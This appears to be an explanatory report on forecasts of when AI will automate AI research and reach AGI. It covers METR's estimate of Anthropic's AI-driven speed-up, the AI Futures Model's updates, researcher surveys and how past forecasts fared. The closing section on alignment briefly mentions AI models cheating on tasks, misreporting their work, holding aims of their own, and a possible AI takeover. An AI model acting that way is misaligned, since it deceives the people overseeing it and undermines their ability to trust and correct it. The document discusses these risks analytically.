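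In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He said the full details would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

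METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising the redactions.

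The result is hard to dismiss as company publicity because Anthropic's public claim had been more modest. In August, the company said publicly that the speed-up from AI was still below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in a private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just under twofold and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

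Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at this factor of two. The company meets it when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it already has. She did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

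The difference between 1.97 and 2 changes the eight-year wait in the earlier example by about three weeks, so a forecaster can ignore it. The share of the speed-up that comes from AI matters much more.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is a 90% increase. If AI causes 80% of that increase, AI alone speeds progress up by 72%, to about 1.7 times the old rate. Splitting the speed-up by multiplication instead of addition gives almost the same answer, since 1.9^0.8 is about 1.67.

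The result depends on two uncertain numbers. METR's estimate of the total ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores are too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

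| Total speed-up | Source of the total | AI's part, if it causes 80% | AI's part, if it causes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | METR's lowest alternative | 1.08x | 1.05x |
| 1.4x | All developers included | 1.32x | 1.20x |
| 1.9x | METR's main estimate | 1.72x | 1.45x |
| 2.9x | METR's highest alternative | 2.52x | 1.95x |

Tadepalli argues that the AI share is below 50%. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so their company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. METR's finding about compute concerns training runs, so compute for experiments could grow faster.

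Greenblatt's formula shows how this could reduce AI's share. If labour and experiment compute both rose to 1.9 times their old-trend levels, progress would also be 1.9 times as fast. If only labour rose, progress would be 1.42 times as fast, so AI's direct effect would explain 47% of the acceleration.

AI may also have caused the extra spending on experiments, but a forecaster still has to separate the two effects. A company can copy an AI researcher at little cost once it has trained the model, whereas more experiments need chips that somebody has to manufacture. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's total spending on computation has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, with no obvious recent jump. Tadepalli's explanation is therefore most plausible if Anthropic has moved chips from other uses to experiments, which it cannot do indefinitely.

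By the same formula, a 1.7-fold gain in overall progress requires much more than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity. With experiment compute unchanged, AI would have to make research labour about 2.6 times as effective. Anthropic's own staff have tried to determine whether it has done so.

### What Anthropic's staff and records suggest

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures came from informal Slack polls. METR called them very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because an individual speedup is not the same as a company-wide speedup.

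A rough calculation supports METR. If research labour were 12 times as effective, progress would be about four times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, even with no extra compute for experiments. The observed speedup of 1.9 times corresponds to labour about 3.2 times as effective. So either staff exaggerated by a factor of nearly four, or most of their extra work did not improve the models.

Anthropic's earlier, more formal survey had problems too. A May review by METR (2026) cited its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Past METR research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. When METR measured the effect of AI on programmers' speed, it found a gain of only 4% to 20%. The true gain was probably larger, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

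Records of finished work do not rely on self-assessment. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents made each researcher more than twice as productive. In one model based on such assumptions, a worker's output is proportional to code^s × other work^(1 − s), where s is the share of coding in the job. If s is one third, eight times as much code doubles output, with other work unchanged.

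Kwa assumes that each line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. But agents tend to make code easier to produce, so people may now write programs that once seemed not worth the effort. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Still, a twofold gain for researchers would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast as before, close to the 1.45 that follows from METR's total and an AI share of one half.

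Anthropic also uses its own models to rate how much of its research AI carries out. In September it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from this data that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year.

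That extrapolation assumes the remaining work is like the work AI has already taken over, but it may be different. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. A company could automate most of its tasks and its progress could still depend on a few people's decisions about what to try.

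### The AI Futures Model before November

The AI Futures Project built the best-known simulation of the feedback loop. In its AI Futures Model, growing effective compute lets AI automate more coding and improves its research taste. Both speed up software progress, which raises effective compute further.

The model needs a threshold for the Automated Coder, the AI that could replace a company's programmers. At first it used METR's time horizons, but the resulting dates varied widely with the assumed shape of the trend. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one based on revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Of the three methods, they prefer coding uplift.

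They also gave a simpler version that anyone can calculate. An uplift of one means that AI gives no help, so they extend the growth of uplift minus one:

months to wait = D × log2((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a current uplift of two, a target of 20 and a doubling time, D, of five months. The extra uplift, meaning the amount above one, therefore has to grow 19-fold, which takes 21 months and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

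He took the growth rate partly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. After he corrected for Mythos Preview being unusually strong, the doubling time became about three and a half months. He settled on five months because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower. If employees always exaggerate uplift minus one by the same proportion, the doubling time is still right, so surveys are more useful for estimating the trend than the current level.

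The next table varies both numbers. The uplift of 1.2 is the top of METR's measured range, and the uplift of four comes from Anthropic's April survey. The eight-month doubling time is an assumption.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | July 2028 | May 2029 | January 2031 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
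| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

Disagreement about how much AI already helps with its own development moves the forecast date by one to almost three years. METR's assessment therefore had a large effect, because it seemed to show how much AI was helping.

In August, the forecasters' overall median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo gave an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. Lifland and colleagues compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress was about 70–90% as fast as in that scenario.

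Some other forecasts predicted even slower progress. In February, Kwa had reduced the model to eight parameters and estimated that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's notes. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

### What the November update did

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts. They estimated that AI was making its own development 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, the chance of reaching that speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

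They then forecast the SAR in several ways:

| Method | Assumption | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | AI keeps taking over research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Staff-reported uplift | Uplift in research labour keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each further point adds uplift by a steadily growing factor | July or December 2027 |
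| Tom Davidson's simple model | Better software alone sustains the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | AI speeds progress up 1.7-fold in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The research-taste result is either July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. The result for uplift per ECI point is December if staff have reported their uplift correctly, and July if automation had no meaningful effect until a year ago. The July date is earlier because all the speed-up would then have come in the past year, which means uplift has been rising faster.

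The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which makes their estimates conservative in one respect. But the uplift method relies on reports from staff, which may be too optimistic. Davidson's model assumes that p exceeds q, so it can't provide evidence that the loop sustains itself.

The filtered model starts with many runs of the AI Futures Model, each with different values for the uncertain parameters. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate for November. In half of those, the SAR had arrived by February 2027, three months after the update. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates became later, because this ruled out many of the runs in which AI improved fastest.

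February looks too early. In a typical run that passed the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. This is hard to believe because METR found that AI still could not make the most important contributions to training without people. The filter also selects runs that were very unlikely under the model. When an outcome with a chance below 4% occurs, the model's structure may be wrong, which better parameters can't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations and reached no strong conclusion.

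They weighed the February date with everything else and forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would follow before 2028. Lifland's forecast for a SAR moved by at least two years in under three months, mainly because of one report whose best evidence is secret. A SAR has to be able to do everything an Automated Coder can, so his August median for a SAR can't have been earlier than January 2030.

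Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by a substantial amount. It therefore describes what is technically possible, and an estimate of the actual chance has to account for a possible slowdown. Suppose a SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The overall chance of arrival in 2027 is then 45%, which makes it less likely than not.

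Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. A single estimate of the current speed can't show whether the acceleration compounds, so a forecaster would need several reliable estimates over time. The closest available are 1.2 for May and 1.7 for November. That is a steep rise, but the November figure depends on METR's guess about AI's share.

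### One company and its benchmarks

METR says it might overestimate the acceleration because AECI measures progress mainly on tasks that a program can check, because METR may have given too little weight to causes besides AI, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also gives reasons why the true figure might be higher, such as signs that some growth rates have risen again and times when AECI understated the growth of real-world effects.

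The focus on checkable tasks weakens this forecast less than it weakens a forecast of AGI. Much AI research has a clear score, such as how much computation a model needs to reach a given error, so AI could speed up its own development before it is good at most other jobs. Choices of research direction are harder to check, because months can pass before anyone knows whether they were right. If AI improves only at the checkable work, the feedback loop will strengthen until human decisions become the bottleneck, and then level off.

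OpenAI's agents failed at most of the company's longer research tasks. This is consistent with METR's finding that AI was helping researchers instead of replacing them, but it is evidence against a SAR arriving within months, because a SAR has to work without human help.

Changes of method can also look like a feedback loop. Epoch AI found a jump in progress at around the time reasoning models appeared. Within the same few months, companies increased the computation used for answering questions, relied more on reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning, so it is hard to attribute the jump to any one of these changes. METR's baseline starts in March 2024 and includes the first year of reasoning models, so their arrival alone can't explain why Anthropic sped up after October 2025. A later change of method could explain part of that speedup, and one year of data is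 too little to show that a faster rate will last.

METR examined only Anthropic. Other companies may use AI just as heavily, but when METR included their models, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Epoch AI's index of the best released models has risen at a steady rate since late 2024. If the whole field had doubled its pace in October 2025 and companies released their models promptly, the index should be rising faster by now.

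These results could be consistent if Anthropic keeps its best models for its own use, because public scores would then lag behind its internal progress. When Anthropic releases its three internal models or their successors, outsiders can check whether they score far enough above the old trend to support an estimate of 1.9. Scores close to that trend would suggest that Anthropic's internal measurements overstated the acceleration, and the case for a SAR in 2027 would lose its main support.

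## How past forecasts have fared and why current ones disagree

The forecast of a SAR in 2027 will prove right or wrong within about a year. Most AGI forecasts take much longer to check, so evidence of their reliability has to come from older predictions and from forecasters' records on questions with shorter deadlines.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dates that experts and amateurs had predicted for human-level AI since about 1950. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates looked much like those of amateurs and those of predictions that had already failed.

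Surveys average out some of this individual error. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts 19 surveys of AI timelines, the first from 1972. Every combined forecast put human-level AI after 2030, so nobody can score them directly yet.

### What machine learning researchers expect

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors of machine learning papers four times since 2016. Its main question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. The group's *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* instructed respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

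AI Impacts published its latest survey round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the results and the earlier dates in the series. The table also includes the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which used an easier target: machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

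| Answers collected | Researchers | 50% chance by | Wait, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 (easier target) | 289 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date for automating every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the latest. Sarma and colleagues' RAND review, written before the latest results came out, uses the 2023 dates of 2047 and 2116, which many articles still repeat. The forecasts for the two questions are now 56 years apart, and AI Impacts still cannot fully explain the gap.

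The latest survey went to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents the leading AI companies, whose researchers now publish less in those venues. The answers were 21 months old when the results were published, so they came before most of the progress in agents.

Small changes in the wording of survey questions greatly affect forecasts. Some respondents estimate the probability that the milestone will arrive within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50, while others estimate the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Zhang and colleagues found that the second version produced timelines 57% shorter than the first. If the first group's median were 40 years, the second group's would be about 17.

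Survey forecasts also depend on the statistical method. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a probability curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The 2016 answers give 2061 if analysts average the probabilities for each year, and 2058 if they take the median of the curves' parameters. This three-year difference is small compared with the effect of question wording.

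Each round of the AI Impacts survey has given an earlier date than the one before. A good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier next year has a reason to move it now. The repeated move to earlier dates suggests that researchers have reacted too slowly to the evidence. This isn't conclusive, since mostly different people answered each time. When Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 people from the 2016 survey, the group's combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though chance could explain a change that large in so small a group.

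Researchers can also bring forward their forecasts for particular tasks without changing when they expect AI to do all of them. Between 2016 and 2019, the date by which they expected AI to write a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, while their date for human-level AI hardly changed.

### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity, including AI, with experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on geopolitical and economic questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups easily beat educated members of the public, and that differences among the groups in the tournament were not significant. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because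 many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Still, the result supports extending trends over short periods unless there is a specific reason to expect a break.

A second test, covering only AI, was an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast around the start of 2025 what the state of AI would be at the end of that year. They were mostly early in their careers, followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly. Half predicted high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

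| Measure | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

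The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from Cybench, but the revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Some of that error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure for OpenAI that was several months old. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct starting figure would have produced only $19 billion. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, found the same pattern in her own answers, which were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

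Forecasters could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For most benchmarks, 77–87% of the ranges contained it, which is about right, but for revenue only 58% did. If ranges were too narrow for a quantity that companies measure in dollars, forecast only one year ahead, then ranges for the arrival of AGI are probably too narrow as well.

### Todd's scores for the past 18 months

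*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) covers a longer period and a wider set of people. Benjamin Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company heads and himself with events up to October 2026, and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Many of the forecasts come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that he joined in August 2025.

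| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
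| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems (researchers) | About 2054 | OpenAI claimed it in September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. He counts three of his five formal forecasts as within his ranges and two as far too slow. His clearest miss was on the FrontierMath benchmark, where a rise in scores he expected to take about five years took 13 months.

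AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to need about 30 years to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Mathematicians have not finished checking OpenAI's proof, which Todd says could take several years, so it is not yet certain that these forecasts missed.

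Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd predicted revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which may prove too optimistic.

Todd attributes his errors mainly to one judgement. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, which made most of his forecasts too low. The misses in the table are therefore closer to one error than to several independent ones. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic on nearly every line.

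That also explains most of the difference from the AI Digest's survey, whose participants had shorter timelines than almost any other group and got 2025 about right. By both sets of scores, extending the recent trend worked well in 2025 and 2026. But eighteen months is too short to test whether the trend will last a decade, and Todd, who had already argued publicly that AGI might come soon, chose the questions himself.

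### How AI 2027 has compared with events

Kokotajlo and colleagues filled their *AI 2027* scenario with figures so that readers could check it as time passed. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's speed. The method divides the scenario's remaining waiting time by the measured speed:

new date = April 2025 + months in the scenario / speed

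In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The first event was 21 months away at publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, it would take 32 months and fall in December 2027, and the second would fall in mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computation and staff, which pushed the period back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

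Results varied by category. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. AI's contribution to research was well behind the prediction, mainly because the group decided that it had overestimated that contribution at the start. The 65% figure gives each category equal weight. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, because seven of them concern computation, which grew roughly as predicted.

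The group's higher figure of 70–90%, from August 2026, is due partly to faster progress and partly to a different test. Lifland and colleagues had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where the scenario had been too fast, and some old predictions about computation. In the scenario, the largest company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd reports that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario also has China merging its AI companies into one national project by mid-2026, but this has not happened.

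The group also keeps a record of its own forecast dates for AGI, which it defines as a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The table comes from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row uses *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their median dates earlier by about a year and a half.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
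|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both medians moved later during 2025, after Lifland corrected the group's forecasting model and a METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. They moved earlier in 2026 because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected, and because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. In November the group went further and forecast a SAR in 2027.

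The 2025 change moved Kokotajlo's median by about two years, but newspapers reported it as a large delay. The Guardian and others compared the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with a later median, or mistook Lifland's settings in the online model for Kokotajlo's.

Forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, which is a good sign, since people defending a position would find reasons to keep it. The changes also show how much the dates depend on recent news. Lifland's date moved four years later in seven months and then began moving earlier. The November change is hard to compare with the others because in August the group decided to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically possible, whereas its members had previously made different assumptions about government action. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks many people who changed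 their dates in November were catching up with evidence they should have used months earlier.

### Current dates

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years by the time *AI 2027* came out. Anthropic has been more specific, predicting what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it should have been more precise. Using a more exact definition of powerful AI, it puts the chance of arrival by then at about 6%. Nobody has tested Todd's rule for company heads over longer periods, but if it held, "within five years" in early 2025 would mean some time between 2030 and 2040.

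The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Combining the experts' two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so their overall median is later than 2050.

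Researchers can give very different answers when the question is looser. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed.

| Forecast | Target | Date |
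|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| The same survey | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
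| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI, which includes assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at a trained person's level | 47% say it exists or will within two years, 66% within five |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR, if nobody deliberately slows AI down | Probably 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 |

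The range extends further at both ends. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, now thinks that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away.

### Why the dates differ

Differences in how AGI is defined explain the largest gaps between forecasts. The AI Impacts survey produced dates 56 years apart for two targets that should arrive together, and the Cybernews poll found that more than a fifth of researchers think AGI is already here. A company head's date can be meaningfully compared with a survey median only if both refer to the same target. But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

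Some forecasters disagree about the threshold for AGI. Lifland and Erdil could expect the same benchmark scores next year and still give AGI dates decades apart, because Erdil thinks benchmarks are much weaker evidence of how close AGI is. Respondents to the Cybernews poll disagreed about a related question, the route to AGI. Just over half thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% thought current methods were enough. If the same people answered the questions about route and timing, at least 18% of the sample thought AGI needed a breakthrough but expected it within five years or believed it had already arrived.

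People are even more clearly divided over how much AI will speed up its own development. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics doubted explosive growth more than people at the leading companies did. There is good reason to take the company staff's view seriously, because they see unreleased models and internal data that academics don't, but they have also chosen to work where people expect AI to advance quickly.

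The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that measured this disagreement. Participants estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024, which would be three times as fast. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for a future in which AI did month-long research projects better than people. The gap may therefore come more from disagreement about when AI will be able to do such projects than from disagreement about what would follow.

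Superforecasters also tend to give more weight to base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. This works well on most questions, because most predicted revolutions don't arrive on time, but it has worked badly on AI since 2025, where growth that would be extraordinary in another industry was already the trend. The base rate for a new technology also depends on which comparison a forecaster chooses. The record of past AGI predictions makes a forecast for 2030 look unlikely, while the past two years of AI benchmarks make a sudden halt look unlikely.

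Incentives probably affect both short and long forecasts. Company heads need investors and recruits, and a short timeline helps them attract both. Academics whose own methods compete with large language models have some reason to doubt that scaling is enough. Lifland used to discount short timelines because he thought that, among people who worry about AI, those who already expected AGI soon were more likely to enter the field. None of this shows that a particular date is wrong, but it is a reason to prefer forecasters who publish their assumptions and let others score their forecasts.

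Lastly, some forecasters won't say AGI has arrived until AI changes the world around them. Dwarkesh Patel observed that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI finds some support for this in the 2025 survey, except that revenue beat even the optimists' forecasts. Someone who dates AGI by its effect on employment will give a later date than someone who dates it by when the system first runs in a data centre, and both could be right.

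### Whether short-range success carries over to AGI

Accurate benchmark forecasts show that a forecaster understands the trend, but they can't show what score would amount to AGI or what happens when AI takes over more of its own development. A forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly until 2030 and still be wrong by 20 years about when AGI arrives.

In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the year's benchmarks slightly worse than people with later dates, with an average score of −0.014 compared with 0.059. Scores overall ranged from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny and could easily be due to chance. The year's results are therefore no reason to trust either group's date for AGI more than the other's.

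The 2026 results are more informative because some forecasters had expected progress to slow. Suppose one person expects AGI around 2030 and another around 2060, and a neutral observer thinks they are equally likely to be right. If the first gave a 30% chance to the FrontierMath scores that AI reached and the second gave 10%, the observer should now favour the first by three to one. But if the second had also given 30%, because they expected fast benchmark progress but still thought AGI was far off, the odds would stay even. The 2026 results therefore count heavily against long timelines that depended on slow progress, and hardly at all against arguments like Erdil's.

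Sarma and colleagues identify the same gap across the field. AGI forecasters have almost no resolved forecasts of the right kind to check their calibration. Leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, so a forecasting question written today may be useless before its deadline. Few independent teams have tested the influential forecasting models for flaws, and outsiders see little of what happens inside AI companies. The RAND review also recommends forecasting bodies that are independent of the companies whose progress they predict.

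Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computation have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were fully independent, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all see the same new AI systems and read one another's forecasts. A single impressive release can therefore move all of their dates at once.

The better tests are events on which the two sides disagree. RAND researchers suggest two that should make people with long timelines reconsider: AI agents independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI systems carrying out more than half of AI research. The best agents can now finish tasks of about one working week, and Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research in August. If both measures keep rising at recent rates, they will pass these thresholds during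 2027. Forecasters who still expect AGI after 2050 could make their position much easier to test by stating now what they think AI will be unable to do once both thresholds are passed.

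## How timeline arguments treat alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. A system could finish weeks-long software projects and do most AI research without being reliably aligned. Benchmark trends barely reflect alignment, so forecasters must decide separately how it affects their dates. Some leave it out, while others treat it as a problem people must solve before the forecast date, a reason the date may slip, or research that AI itself will speed up.

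### Targets that measure only ability

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander considers two milestones. At the first, AI can handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs, and at the second it clearly outthinks the most brilliant people in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that the gap between them will be less than a year, 50% less than four years and 75% less than ten. Both tests measure only capability, so an AI with aims of its own would meet them as easily as an obedient one, though Alexander discusses alignment at length elsewhere.

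The main question in the AI Impacts surveys also leaves out alignment and covers only ability and cost. This keeps the question simple, because two people can agree on when AI will be able to run a company and still disagree about whether it will do so honestly.

In practice, capability and alignment overlap. Because METR corrects for cheating, a model that cheats more has a shorter measured time horizon, even if it could have done the tasks properly. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone also depends on trust, since no sensible company would rely solely on AIs to do its research if it couldn't trust their results. If the first AI with the necessary skill often misreports what it has done, the SAR milestone will arrive later than the skill.

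### Alignment as a deadline

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used their timeline forecast to argue that the whole AI industry should pause or substantially slow its most advanced work, and that an international agreement should follow. They expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they think companies are not on track to align one. A company would then use its SAR to build more capable successors, which they argue would put people in an extremely bad position if the SAR were misaligned. They also think China could probably steal the recipe for training a SAR, and perhaps the finished model.

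The trend supports only the predicted date in this argument. No benchmark measures how far companies are from being able to align a SAR, so the claim that they don't know how needs separate evidence. The date makes this gap in knowledge urgent, because it would matter less if researchers had 20 years to close it.

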